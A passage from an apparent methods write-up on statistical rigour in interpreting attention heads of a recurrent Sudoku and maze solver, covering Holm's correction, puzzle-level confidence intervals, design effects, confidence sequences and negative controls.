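In the invented layer, the mean is −0.02 without the strong head and +0.04 without any one of the others. The change of sign shows that the positive result depends on a single head. This check can miss a result that depends on two strong heads. With two heads at +0.40 and six at −0.02, the mean is +0.085, and omitting one strong head still leaves +0.04, although three quarters of the heads are negative. The share of positive heads reveals this, so it is worth reporting alongside the leave-one-out means. Leaving a head out of the average changes only the arithmetic, whereas switching it off inside the model is a different experiment, which would take 32 separate evaluations for AIR if done one head at a time.

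### Picking one head out of 32

Once all 32 values are on the page, it is natural to pick out the best one. The trouble is that the best of 32 can look impressive by luck. Suppose no head has any real effect, and we test each one at the 5% level, meaning that a test gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

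On Sudoku there are five informative contrasts per head: Δ_nbr and Δ_ent for both kinds of query, and Δ_viol for violation-adjacent ones. That makes 160 tests, which would produce eight false positives on average if there were no real effects. Heads in the same model are unlikely to be independent. Dependence changes the 81% chance of at least one false positive in 32 tests, but the expected number across all 160 is still eight.

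Ranking heads has a similar weakness. *SpiralFormer* labels a head "dynamic" if its change across loops is in the top 40% of all heads, so 12 or 13 heads out of 32 would get the label even if none of them changed much.

Holm's correction is a standard way to limit false positives when there are many tests. It works on p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. For m tests:

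1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is larger than that, stop, and treat none of the results as significant.
3. Otherwise, compare the next one with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
4. At the first p-value that misses its threshold, stop. That result and all those after it fail.

With 32 heads, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0016. Equivalently, we can multiply the p-values, from smallest to largest, by 32, 31, 30 and so on, and compare the products with 0.05.

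Shen and colleagues use the correction on accuracy rather than attention. They trained six versions of AIR in which the L-update and H-update receive different numbers of copies of the puzzle, and two in which both receive the same number. Comparing each of the six with each of the two gives twelve tests per task. On mazes, four of the twelve have p-values below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Multiplier | Adjusted p-value | Below 0.05? |
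|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00265 | 12 | 0.0318 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00671 | 11 | 0.0738 | No |
| 3 | 0.0127 | 10 | 0.127 | No |
| 4 | 0.0452 | 9 | 0.407 | No |

Only one comparison survives. Without the correction, a reader might have counted four pieces of evidence that unequal copies help on mazes.

P-values are adjusted in order from smallest to largest, and no adjusted value may be smaller than one before it. Otherwise a weaker result could look more significant than a stronger one. On Sudoku, the three largest p-values are 0.00423, 0.00426 and 0.00748, with multipliers 3, 2 and 1. The products are 0.0127, 0.0085 and 0.0075, so Shen and colleagues correctly list all three adjusted values as 0.0127.

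The procedure keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose k of the m tests have no real effect behind them. When the procedure first accepts one of these k, it has so far accepted only real effects, so at least k tests remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/k. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the k p-values to fall below 0.05/k. Each does so with probability at most 0.05/k, so the probability that any of them does is at most 0.05. This bound holds even when the tests are not independent, which makes the procedure suitable for heads that share a model.

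Shen and colleagues don't apply Holm's correction to their attention tables, but it would hardly change their results. They report every layer instead of picking one, and most values are many times larger than their margins of error. The weakest of the 20 informative Sudoku entries is the layer 1 gap of 0.002 ± 0.001. Holm's correction compares the largest p-value with the ordinary threshold of 0.05 if all the others have passed, and this interval stays just above zero. The correction would matter more if someone used the per-head values to claim that a particular head preferentially attends to violated cells.

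### Choosing on some puzzles, measuring on others

Holm's correction limits false positives, but it doesn't stop the largest measured contrast from being an overestimate. Suppose all 32 heads have a true contrast of 0.02, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest measurement will average about 0.04, twice the true value, only because we picked the head with the largest positive error.

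Fresh data removes this bias. For AIR, a researcher would split the 1,000 test puzzles at random into two halves and use the first half to choose a head. Before looking at the second half, the researcher would write down the layer, head, contrast and cycles, then measure exactly that on the second half and report only the new value. The split has to be by puzzle, because if cells from one puzzle were in both halves, the halves would share some of the same chance variation. Using half as many puzzles makes the confidence interval about 1.4 times as wide, which is acceptable when the intervals are as narrow as ±0.002.

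The second half can serve as an independent test only once. If the chosen head does poorly there and the researcher picks another, the second half has become part of the selection. Swapping the halves is a useful extra check, because if selecting on each half leads to a different head, there may be no single head worth focusing on.

All three maze pictures and the maze trace come from head 7 of layer 0, although the puzzles and query cells vary. Head 7 may be a particularly clear example of what most heads do, or it may be the only head in the layer that does it. Measuring all eight heads on unseen mazes would show which is true.

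### Four layers are not four repeats

A positive gap in all four layers could have a single cause, because the layers aren't independent. In a Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector at every position, called the residual stream, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from the result. If adding the puzzle to the L-update makes layer 0 behave differently, layers 1, 2 and 3 all receive different inputs from those they would get in an H-update, and they could show a gap for that reason alone. Four positive signs would have a one-in-sixteen chance if each were an independent coin toss, but that calculation doesn't apply to layers that depend on each other.

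Recurrence makes the layers even more dependent on one another. The output of layer 3 becomes the new state, which layer 0 reads in the next update. By cycle 2, the input to layer 0 has passed through every layer many times.

Kadem and Zheng describe how such dependence complicates claims about single heads. Heads interact through the residual stream, and later parts of a network can compensate for a missing head. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both may change a lot, so how much a head matters depends on which other heads are running. Likewise, a contrast measured in layer 3 might be different if one of the three layers before it changed.

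So the four layers support the conclusion that the locality gap is not confined to layer 0, which is narrower than what four repeats would support. Other training runs are needed to test whether the effect would reappear if the model were trained again.

Dependence also changes how we should read the reversal in Δ_viol. Less attention to violated cells in layer 0 and more in layers 2 and 3 might be two steps of one computation, in which the model first collects digits from neighbours without a conflict and then attends to the cells that conflict. This is a guess, as Shen and colleagues describe the pattern across layers but don't explain it. They do offer an explanation for the difference between the tasks, though they say they have not tested it directly. They suggest that finding conflicting cells is useful in Sudoku because a cell has to agree with its whole row, column and box, whereas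 a maze path cell only has to connect to its neighbours.

### Head roles across recursive depth

A layer number and a head number identify one set of weights, but in a recurrent model those weights may behave differently from one step to the next. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, studied an extreme case, a Sudoku model that applies a single layer of eight heads up to 18 times. Because there is only one layer, any change in attention with depth has to be a change between steps. The model also has memory tokens, extra positions it can use as scratch space, and the version in the attention analysis has 16 of them.

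Sapunov compares attention at steps 0, 9 and 17. At step 0 it is diffuse. By step 9, attention between cells forms blocks that match the rows, columns and boxes of Sudoku, and by step 17 the blocks are sharper. These maps are averages over the eight heads, so the diffuse map at step 0 could come from eight sharp heads attending to different places. The comparison still shows that heads change between steps, because the average would stay the same if every head kept the same map.

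Sapunov also describes each head at step 17. Head 4 sends 34% of the cells' attention to the memory tokens, and Sapunov calls it a memory reader. Heads 2 and 6 send about 1% there and show regular patterns across the board, which Sapunov interprets as passing constraints between cells. In a model that failed to train and solved no puzzles, no head sent more than 16% to memory, and the constraint patterns were absent.

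If attention were spread evenly over all 97 positions, the 16 memory tokens would receive 16.5% of it. Head 4 gives them about twice that share, and the failed model never exceeds 16.5%. The "memory writers", heads 1 and 3, are less convincing. Sapunov names them for how much of their attention the memory tokens send to the cells, 81% and 80%. Even attention would send about 84% (81/97), so both heads are slightly below the level expected without any specialisation. Head 6 reaches 100% on the same measure but is named for its column pattern.

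Sapunov summarises the result as heads specialising across recursive depth. The evidence comes from one trained model, where the average over heads changes from step to step and the heads differ from one another at the last step. It doesn't show how each head changes across steps, so we can't tell whether head 6 already attended by column at step 5 or did something else first. The evidence supports "head 6 attends by column" only at step 17.

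Looped language models seem to be steadier. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports movement ratios from 0.02 to 0.44, where 0 means a fixed role. The study also shuffles the head labels within each iteration and recomputes the ratio. Shuffling would make no difference if heads had no lasting identity, but it changed the ratio for every model and dataset. About half of the movement was a drift that all heads shared. Removing it lowered the highest ratio, for Ouro-1.4B, from 0.44 to 0.24.

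The difference from Sapunov's model may come from the number of layers. A model with one layer has to use the same eight heads for every stage of the work, while the loops in the language models have between 4 and 48 layers that can divide the work. AIR has four layers, at the low end of that range. The language study measured only the last layer of each loop, so heads could also be switching roles in the other layers.

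Given the shared drift, a useful measurement for AIR would be the difference between each head's contrast and its layer's average. If the differences are small, the eight heads shift together between L-updates and H-updates, and the published averages describe them well. Large differences would mean that the effect comes from particular heads.

A head may change its attention pattern between steps because the model's internal state has changed or because the model receives a marker for each step. In Sapunov's model, this marker is a learned vector. *LoopViT* (2026), a looped vision model for abstract grid puzzles, also uses step markers. With such markers, a head can learn to behave differently at steps 3 and 12 even if the board hasn't changed. Sapunov's model can be used to test which cause is responsible, because its markers start over when it runs beyond its 18 training steps. At step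 19, the model receives the first step's marker again, but its internal state is that of a long run. If the heads returned to their early patterns there, the marker would be responsible, and if they kept their late patterns, the state would be.

AIR has no step marker, so the state is the only candidate there. The −0.018 for violated cells in layer 0 is an average over eight cycles. It could hold throughout the run or come from a few early cycles, when the board has many clashes. Separate values for each layer and cycle would show which, and they require only the attention maps that Shen and colleagues already extracted.

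## Confidence intervals that count puzzles, not cells

Measuring every head, layer and sampled cycle produces up to 16,384 neighbourhood contrasts per Sudoku, or about 16 million for a thousand puzzles. These contrasts all come from the same thousand puzzles, so the width of a confidence interval should depend mainly on the number of puzzles. Treating the contrasts as independent would make even a minute average difference seem beyond doubt.

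A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures a population's true average in 95% of samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language model test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. For AIR, the equivalent population is all Sudokus of the same kind as the test puzzles, which are hard and have 17 clues. The interval doesn't cover easier Sudokus or variation between training runs.

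### Cells within puzzles

The values are nested, with heads and cycles within query cells and query cells within puzzles. Cells in the same puzzle share its clues, states and mistakes, and later cycles may largely repeat earlier ones, so another cell or cycle from that puzzle adds less information than a cell from a new puzzle.

Biologists call it pseudoreplication when someone treats measurements from the same subject as independent. For example, a neuroscientist might record 200 neurons in each of three mice and then analyse the 600 neurons as if each came from a different mouse. The recordings may describe those three mice precisely, but three mice can't show much about mice in general. For AIR, the puzzles correspond to the mice and the cells to the neurons.

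The puzzle is the right unit only if the puzzles are independent. If a test set contained rotated copies of one Sudoku, all the copies would count as one unit. Miller discusses a real example, the maths test MGSM, which has the same 250 questions in ten languages, so its 2,500 questions form only 250 independent units.

### How much too narrow the naive interval is

Suppose there are K puzzles with m cells each, so n = Km cells in total. Each cell's contrast has variance s², and any two cells in the same puzzle have a correlation of r. If the cells were independent, the variance of their average would be s²/n. To allow for the correlation, Miller adds a term for every pair of values from the same group:

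variance = s²/n + (1/n²) × Σ (value i − mean)(value j − mean), summed over all pairs i ≠ j in the same puzzle

Each puzzle has m(m − 1) such pairs, counting both orders, and each pair contributes r s² on average. The second term is therefore K m(m − 1) r s² / n², which simplifies to (m − 1) r s²/n. Adding the two terms gives

variance = (s²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect. It is 1 if the cells are uncorrelated and m if they are perfectly correlated, in which case each puzzle counts only once.

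Take 500 puzzles with 64 blank cells each and a correlation of 0.3:

design effect = 1 + 63 × 0.3 = 19.9

effective number of cells = 32,000 / 19.9 ≈ 1,600

The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the naive interval is too narrow by a factor of √19.9, or about 4.5. If the correct interval were 0.010 ± 0.018, the naive one would be 0.010 ± 0.004, making an uncertain result look firm.

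Adding puzzles is the only way to make the average much more precise, because measuring more cells per puzzle helps very little. With ten cells from each of the 500 puzzles, the effective number is already about 1,350. With all 64 it is 1,600, and it could never exceed 500/0.3, or about 1,670. Counting the eight sampled cycles as separate values makes the mistake worse, because each puzzle would then contribute 512 values. If the correlation were still 0.3, the naive interval would be about 12 times too narrow.

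Shen and colleagues do not publish the within-puzzle correlation, so 0.3 is an assumption. Miller's measurements on language models give an idea of realistic values. For three tests with grouped questions, Miller compared the naive standard error with one that allows for the grouping. A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an average, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the average. The last column below comes from solving the design effect formula for r, assuming groups of equal size.

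| Test | Questions | Groups | Grouped error ÷ naive error | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions per passage) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (one question in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (several questions per passage) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The correction ranges from slight to threefold, so guessing it in advance isn't safe. *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, cites Miller for the factor of three but attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item. In Miller's data, it comes from different questions about the same passage, which is closer to having different cells in the same puzzle.

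### Two ways to compute the interval

The simplest remedy is to reduce each puzzle to a single number before computing anything else:

1. For each puzzle, average the contrast over its heads, sampled cycles and query cells. Call the result d.
2. Take the mean of d over all K puzzles.
3. Compute the standard deviation of d between puzzles, s_d = √[ Σ (d − mean)² / (K − 1) ].
4. Report the mean ± 1.96 × s_d / √K.

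This doesn't require an estimate of r. Correlation within a puzzle makes the puzzle averages vary more, and s_d measures that variation directly.

The alternative is a cluster bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples of puzzles:

1. Draw K puzzles at random from the K available, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the cells of every puzzle drawn.
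2. Recompute the average from this new set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each draw must take a whole puzzle, because drawing individual cells would break up the groups and reproduce the naive interval. More draws would not correct this.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions and reserves it for more complicated estimates. One such estimate is the share of the L-update's extra attention that falls on wrongly decoded cells in mazes, which is about 41% in layer 0 and 49% in layer 3. Each share is a ratio of two averages over the same mazes, so an interval for either average alone is not enough. Resampling whole mazes and recomputing both shares each time would show whether the rise from layer 0 to layer 3 is larger than chance variation.

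Shen and colleagues describe their intervals as puzzle-level, so they avoid the mistake of counting cells. They give no formula, so it's unclear whether they used the 1.96 rule or a bootstrap. For an average over hundreds of puzzles, the two methods should give nearly the same interval. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes an author checklist that has items for both the source of variation behind an error bar and the method of calculating it. The attention tables for AIR give only the source.

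### From the interval back to the puzzles

An interval for the average can be very narrow even if individual puzzles differ widely. To recover the spread between puzzles, we can run the last step of the calculation backwards:

s_d = (half-width / 1.96) × √K

In layer 3, the published Δ_nbr for control queries is 0.244 ± 0.002 over 489 puzzles. This gives

s_d = (0.002 / 1.96) × √489 ≈ 0.023

A puzzle with no effect would lie more than ten standard deviations below the mean. If the puzzle averages follow a bell curve, essentially every puzzle shows the effect, and about 95% lie between 0.20 and 0.29. Whatever the distribution, Cantelli's inequality limits the share of values k or more standard deviations below the mean to at most 1/(1 + k²). At most four of the 489 puzzles can therefore have a contrast of zero or less, or six after allowing for rounding in the published figures.

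Layer 1 is very different. For violation-adjacent queries, the published value is 0.002 ± 0.001 over 829 puzzles, so

s_d = (0.001 / 1.96) × √829 ≈ 0.015

The spread is about seven times the mean. If the contrasts were normally distributed, only about 55% of puzzles would have a positive contrast, and in the other 370 or so the L-update would be less local than the H-update. The interval excludes zero because 829 puzzles are enough to detect a small mean contrast despite the wide spread.

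The 55% is approximate because the published figures are rounded. A published 0.001 could be from 0.0005 to 0.0015, and the mean could be from 0.0015 to 0.0025. Across those ranges, the share runs from 53% to 63%. In the least favourable case, the lower end of the interval is at zero.

The same calculation for all the violation-adjacent entries on Sudoku gives the following, with the range due to rounding in brackets:

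| Layer | Δ_nbr | Spread between puzzles | Estimated share positive | Δ_viol | Spread between puzzles | Estimated share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.017 | 0.029 | 72% (67–79) | −0.018 | 0.029 | 27% (20–32) |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 55% (53–63) | +0.006 | 0.015 | 66% (60–81) |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.015 | over 99% (96–100) | +0.028 | 0.015 | 97% (89–100) |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.029 | 90% (84–96) | +0.037 | 0.029 | 90% (84–96) |

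All eight averages differ from zero by the usual standard, but some effects are much more consistent across puzzles than others. The locality gap appears in nearly every puzzle in layer 2, but is absent or reversed in more than a quarter of them in layer 0. Layers 2 and 3 have almost the same mean Δ_nbr, but the spread is about twice as large in layer 3, so the gap there is less dependable from puzzle to puzzle. The extra attention to violated cells in layers 2 and 3 looks typical as well as statistically clear, which strengthens the claim that it exists.

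These shares assume a bell curve, which the published numbers can't confirm. Suppose 10% of puzzles had a contrast of +0.047 and the other 90% had −0.003. The mean would be 0.002 and the spread 0.015, exactly as in layer 1. The mean and spread would be the same if 90% of puzzles had +0.007 and 10% had −0.043. So an entry of 0.002 ± 0.001 could come from an effect present in one puzzle out of ten or in nine out of ten.

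Some of the spread is also noise. A puzzle with one or two violation-adjacent queries has a much less reliable average than a puzzle with sixty, so its sign may be wrong by chance. This makes the shares less accurate, most of all in layer 1, where the typical contrast is close to zero.

It would be easy to publish the actual share of puzzles with a positive contrast next to each mean, since step 1 of the calculation already produces one number per puzzle. The share needs its own interval, which for a share p is

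p ± 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p) / K ]

For 55% of 829 puzzles, this gives 55% ± 3.4 percentage points. A histogram of the puzzle averages would be better still, because readers could tell the invented cases above apart at a glance.

### Equal weight for puzzles or for cells

Averaging within each puzzle gives every puzzle the same weight, however many query cells it contributes. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose 90 puzzles have four violation-adjacent queries each, all with a contrast of +0.10, and ten puzzles have sixty such queries each, all with −0.10. The puzzle-weighted and cell-weighted averages are

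(90 × 0.10 − 10 × 0.10) / 100 = +0.08

(360 × 0.10 − 600 × 0.10) / 960 = −0.025

Both are correct, because a random puzzle probably has a positive contrast but a random violation-adjacent cell probably has a negative one.

This could easily happen in AIR, because the number of violation-adjacent queries depends on how badly the model is doing. A puzzle that AIR solves by cycle 4 contributes a few such queries from cycle 2, whereas one it never solves may contribute dozens from every sampled cycle. Cell weighting would therefore let the unsolved puzzles dominate the average. Puzzle weighting prevents this, but it gives a puzzle with a single query as much influence as one with hundreds. For a claim about how AIR handles Sudokus in general, the puzzle-weighted average seems better.

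Weighting by cell doesn't require treating cells as independent. Miller's grouped formula keeps the cell-weighted average and widens its interval to allow for correlation within puzzles. If all puzzles have the same number of cells, it agrees with the puzzle-level calculation, apart from a negligible difference between K and K − 1. Otherwise, the two methods estimate different averages, and a large gap between them would be worth investigating. Miller also recommends publishing the numbers of questions and groups. Shen and colleagues give the number of puzzles but not of queries, so readers can't tell how unevenly the puzzles contribute.

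### Puzzles that supply both kinds of query

The 829 violation-adjacent puzzles and the 489 control puzzles come from the same 1,000, so the two groups must overlap:

829 + 489 − 1,000 = 318

So at least 318 puzzles appear in both classes, about two thirds of those with control queries. On mazes the minimum overlap is 297 + 746 − 1,000 = 43. A puzzle can be in both classes because a board may have clashes in only one corner, and because clashes disappear as the model repairs the board.

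Because of the overlap, the two classes are not independent samples. For independent samples, the standard error of a difference between two averages A and B is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If both averages come from the same puzzles, Miller's paired formula applies:

SE of difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the difference in half. A negative correlation would increase it. A researcher can avoid the formula by subtracting one class average from the other for every puzzle that appears in both classes, then computing an ordinary puzzle-level interval from the differences. The contrasts already use pairing, since Δ_nbr subtracts the H-update's attention from the L-update's for the same query cell.

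Pairing also keeps differences between puzzles from looking like an effect of nearby violations. Suppose the contrast depended only on the puzzle, with 0.24 for every query in an easy puzzle and 0.04 for every query in a hard one. Easy puzzles would supply most of the control queries and hard ones most of the violation-adjacent queries, so the class averages would differ widely even though nearby violations made no difference within any puzzle. A paired comparison would correctly give a difference of zero.

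The published spreads make that explanation implausible for layer 3. Nearly all the control averages are above 0.20. The violation-adjacent averages have a mean of 0.037 and a spread of 0.029, so a value of 0.20 would be more than five standard deviations above their mean. At least 318 puzzles are in both classes, so many of them must have a large contrast for control queries and a small one for violation-adjacent queries. The question remains open for layer 1, where the means are 0.015 and 0.002 and the spreads are about 0.011 and 0.015, so the two distributions overlap heavily.

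Pairing by puzzle doesn't control for time, because a puzzle's violation-adjacent queries tend to come from early cycles and its control queries from late ones. Comparing queries from the same puzzle and the same cycle would separate the effect of nearby violations from the effect of time. However, there may be few puzzles with both kinds of query in the same cycle, so the analysis would probably rest on fewer than 318 puzzles.

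The puzzle counts are also lower than expected. In the tests where Shen and colleagues alter the attention, the unaltered model solves 55.2% of 1,000 Sudokus, averaged over five training runs. Each solved puzzle should supply control queries by the last sampled cycle, so there should be about 550 control puzzles, but the published count is 489. A weaker checkpoint or a different set of 1,000 puzzles could explain the difference.

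The shortfall is harder to explain on mazes. The query cells in a maze are those on the solution path, and a path cell is a control query if none of its four adjacent cells is wrongly decoded. The model decodes about 99% of maze cells correctly by the end, so almost every maze should have at least one control query, yet 254 of the 1,000 have none. Shen and colleagues may have analysed only some of the path cells, but they describe no such selection. If they did leave some out systematically, a confidence interval wouldn't correct for it, because the interval only accounts for chance in which puzzles were sampled.

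### Samples of a few puzzles

The multiplier 1.96 assumes that the sample is large enough to estimate the spread reliably. With few puzzles, the usual correction is a larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution: about 2.05 for 30 puzzles, 2.26 for ten and 4.30 for three. This correction assumes that the puzzle averages roughly follow a bell curve, which is difficult to check with ten values. The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because it only resamples the existing puzzles, and three puzzles allow just ten different resamples.

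A small sample can still be enough if the effect is large and consistent. With a spread of 0.023, ten puzzles would give an interval of about ±0.016 around the layer 3 control mean of 0.244. Ten puzzles with the layer 1 spread of 0.015 would give about ±0.011, more than five times the mean of 0.002. Miller gives a formula for choosing the number in advance. To detect an average effect of size δ with a probability of 80%, using a 5% test, one needs

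K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s_d² / δ²

For s_d = 0.015 and δ = 0.002, K is about 440 puzzles. A pilot sample can provide the estimate of s_d if it keeps each puzzle's query cells together.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses an interval that holds for any sample size and does not assume a normal distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, its 95% half-width is √[ ln(2/0.05) / (2K) ]. Δ_nbr can range from −1 to 1, so the half-width doubles. For the 489 control puzzles in layer 3, this gives 0.244 ± 0.123, which is about sixty times as wide as the published interval but still excludes zero. For the 829 puzzles in layer 1, it gives 0.002 ± 0.094, which is too wide to be useful. The intervals are this wide because the formula uses the possible range of the scores, not how little they actually vary. Reducing the half-width to 0.002 would take about 1.8 million puzzles, more than four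 times the number in the held-out Sudoku set.

### Checking the result while the data come in

All the intervals so far assume that the researchers fixed the number of puzzles before seeing any results. Interpretability researchers often add puzzles after looking at the results. For example, they might analyze 100 puzzles, look at the interval, and add another 100 if it still includes zero. Each look is another chance for a false positive. If there is no real effect, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, produces a false positive about 14% of the time. With ten batches, the figure is about 19%.

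Asiaee addresses this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with a joint probability of 95%. A researcher can look as often as desired and stop at any point. In the simplest version, the permitted error of 5% is divided among all possible sample sizes. The share for size K is

error(K) = 0.05 × 6 / (π² K²)

The sum of 1/K² over all positive whole numbers K is π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly 0.05. The half-width at size K is √[ ln(2/error(K)) / (2K) ], and it is again doubled for Δ_nbr.

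However, the sequence gives a wider interval. At 489 puzzles, the half-width for Δ_nbr rises from 0.123 to 0.260, so the interval around the layer 3 mean of 0.244 includes zero. If the mean stayed the same, the sequence would exclude zero after about 570 puzzles. Asiaee also describes a more efficient version that adapts to the variation in the data. In experiments on image and language models, it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to reach a conclusion.

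Each new observation in the sequence should be the average for a complete new puzzle, because Asiaee's guarantee assumes independently drawn inputs. Adding one cell at a time would violate that assumption, as it does for an ordinary interval.

A researcher doesn't need a confidence sequence to analyze a fixed set of 1,000 test puzzles, such as the one in the AIR study, if they analyze the whole set only once. Asiaee accepts ordinary large-sample intervals when the sample size is set in advance. A confidence sequence also protects only against repeated looks at the same measurement. If a researcher changes the sampled cycles or the definition of the neighbourhood after seeing the results, the new measurement needs fresh puzzles, as does a head picked for its large contrast.

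## Control inputs where the effect should be absent

A narrow confidence interval makes chance an unlikely explanation for a contrast, but it doesn't rule out a mundane cause. Researchers can test for one with a negative control, a comparison in which the claimed effect should be absent but the mundane cause would still operate. If the contrast also appears there, the mundane cause is probably responsible.

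*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study in which older people vaccinated against flu were less likely to be hospitalised during the flu season. The months before the season served as a control, because there was little flu for the vaccine to prevent then, but any existing difference in health would still affect hospitalisation. The association was virtually the same in those months, which suggested that the vaccinated people were healthier to begin with.

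A control is useless if both explanations predict the same result. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper for epidemiologists, therefore asks researchers to state in advance the suspected source of bias and its expected direction.

### A zero that could not be anything else

In the AIR tables, Δ_viol on control queries is 0.000 ± 0.000 in every layer, for both Sudoku and mazes. As Shen and colleagues note, it is zero by construction, so this control does not test the model's attention. An untrained model would give the same result, and so would a model that attended only to violated cells. A nonzero value could only come from a mistake in the code, such as taking violation labels from the wrong cycle.

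*Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids a similar problem. It compares pairs of randomised image models to measure how different two unrelated networks look under its method. One of the architectures starts with a final layer of zeros by default, so any two untrained copies would be trivially indistinguishable. The study therefore starts from trained models and randomises most of their layers.

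We can also design a control for Δ_viol that is able to fail. Choose four neighbours of each control query at random, label them "violated", and compute Δ_viol with these false labels. On average, four of the 20 neighbours receive a fifth of the extra attention to the neighbourhood. In layer 3 that is

0.244 × 4/20 = 0.049

which is more than the 0.037 that Shen and colleagues measured for real violations. A positive Δ_viol of this size can therefore arise without any violations at all.

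This control is too strict because the locality gap is much larger on control queries than on violation-adjacent ones. Four random neighbours of a violation-adjacent query would receive only 0.037 × 4/20 = 0.007 on average. A fair comparison has to stay within the same neighbourhood.

### Attention per cell inside the neighbourhood

Shen and colleagues make this comparison by measuring attention per cell. For a query cell and one type of update, let ρ(violated) be the total attention on the violated neighbours divided by their number, and let ρ(other) be the same for the remaining neighbours. The within-neighbourhood control is a difference of differences:

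control = [ρ_L(violated) − ρ_H(violated)] − [ρ_L(other) − ρ_H(other)]

The first bracket is the L-update's extra attention to a typical violated neighbour, and the second is its extra attention to a typical neighbour that breaks no rule. The control requires both kinds of neighbour, so Shen and colleagues leave out queries that have only one kind.

Suppose that 4 of the 20 neighbours are violated, and that the L-update spreads 0.60 of its attention evenly over the neighbourhood while the H-update spreads 0.40. Each neighbour gets 0.03 from L and 0.02 from H. The raw contrast is

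Δ_viol = 4 × 0.03 − 4 × 0.02 = +0.04

although neither update distinguishes violated cells from others. The control gives the right answer:

(0.03 − 0.02) − (0.03 − 0.02) = 0

On Sudoku, Shen and colleagues report a control value near zero in layers 0 and 1, +0.0025 in layer 2 and +0.0046 in layer 3. Attention spread evenly over the board would give each cell 1/81, or about 0.0123, so the extra attention to a violated cell is about 20% of the uniform level in layer 2 and 37% in layer 3. On mazes, where the neighbourhood is the four adjacent cells, the control value is near zero in every layer.

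Shen and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the control and no exact values for the results near zero. We can make a rough check using their averages for the other contrasts. If every query had v violated neighbours, the control would be

Δ_viol / v − (Δ_nbr − Δ_viol) / (20 − v)

Setting v to 8 reproduces both of the published values:

| Layer | Control expected with 8 violated neighbours | Control reported |
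|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0052 | near zero |
| 1 | +0.0011 | near zero |
| 2 | +0.0025 | +0.0025 |
| 3 | +0.0046 | +0.0046 |

Layer 0 is the exception, because its expected value is further from zero than the result in layer 3. Real queries differ in how many violated neighbours they have, and a query with only one can strongly raise or lower the per-cell average. This could bring the true value for layer 0 close to zero. Otherwise, "near zero" may describe a clear negative effect, with L-updates avoiding violated cells in layer 0 about as much as they favour them in layer 3. Reporting the layer 0 value with an interval would show which explanation is right.

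### When locality multiplies attention

The control gives zero if the L-update adds the same amount of attention to every neighbour, but it can fail if the L-update multiplies attention instead. Suppose again that 4 of 20 neighbours are violated. The H-update gives 0.03 to each violated neighbour and 0.0175 to each of the others, and the L-update multiplies all these weights by 1.5.

| | H-update | L-update |
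|---|---|---|
| Each violated neighbour | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| Each other neighbour | 0.0175 | 0.02625 |
| All 4 violated neighbours | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| All 20 neighbours | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Violated share of neighbourhood attention | 30% | 30% |

The control is

(0.045 − 0.03) − (0.02625 − 0.0175) = +0.00625

This is larger than either published value, although both updates put exactly 30% of their neighbourhood attention on violated cells. More generally, if the L-update multiplies every neighbour's weight by c, the control equals (c − 1) × [ρ_H(violated) − ρ_H(other)], which is positive whenever L is more local and H favours violated cells.

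Multiplication is a natural case to consider because attention weights come from a softmax. If a head becomes more local only because the scores outside the neighbourhood fall, the softmax numerators inside it stay the same and the shared denominator shrinks, so every weight in the neighbourhood grows by the same factor.

This is an arithmetical point about the control, not a published finding about AIR. Comparing shares fixes the problem. An update's share is its attention on violated neighbours divided by its attention on the whole neighbourhood. Subtracting the H-update's share from the L-update's gives 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 in the example.

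The analysis should calculate the shares separately for each head. Suppose one head always puts 50% of its neighbourhood attention on violated cells and another always puts 10%. If the first head's neighbourhood mass rises from 0.2 under H to 0.6 under L, while the second head's stays at 0.4, the combined share rises from 23% to 34% even though neither head's own share has changed. A share is also unreliable when a head puts almost no attention on the neighbourhood, so the analysis needs a minimum neighbourhood mass, fixed in advance.

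The published averages make multiplication an unlikely explanation for layer 3, because it would also increase the weights of neighbours that break no rule, and these receive no extra attention from L on average. The averages are less decisive for layer 2. Violated cells receive 0.028 of the 0.040 in extra attention, so multiplication could explain the result if they already held about 70% of the H-update's neighbourhood attention. With 8 of 20 neighbours violated, an even spread would give them 40%, so H's attention would have to be strongly skewed towards them even without L.

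### Matching cells and matching queries

Violated cells may also differ from their neighbours in ways unrelated to rule-breaking. Only the L-update receives the encoded puzzle, which marks each cell as a clue or a blank, so L and H could treat clues differently. If violated cells include fewer clues than the other neighbours do, the control will pick up that difference.

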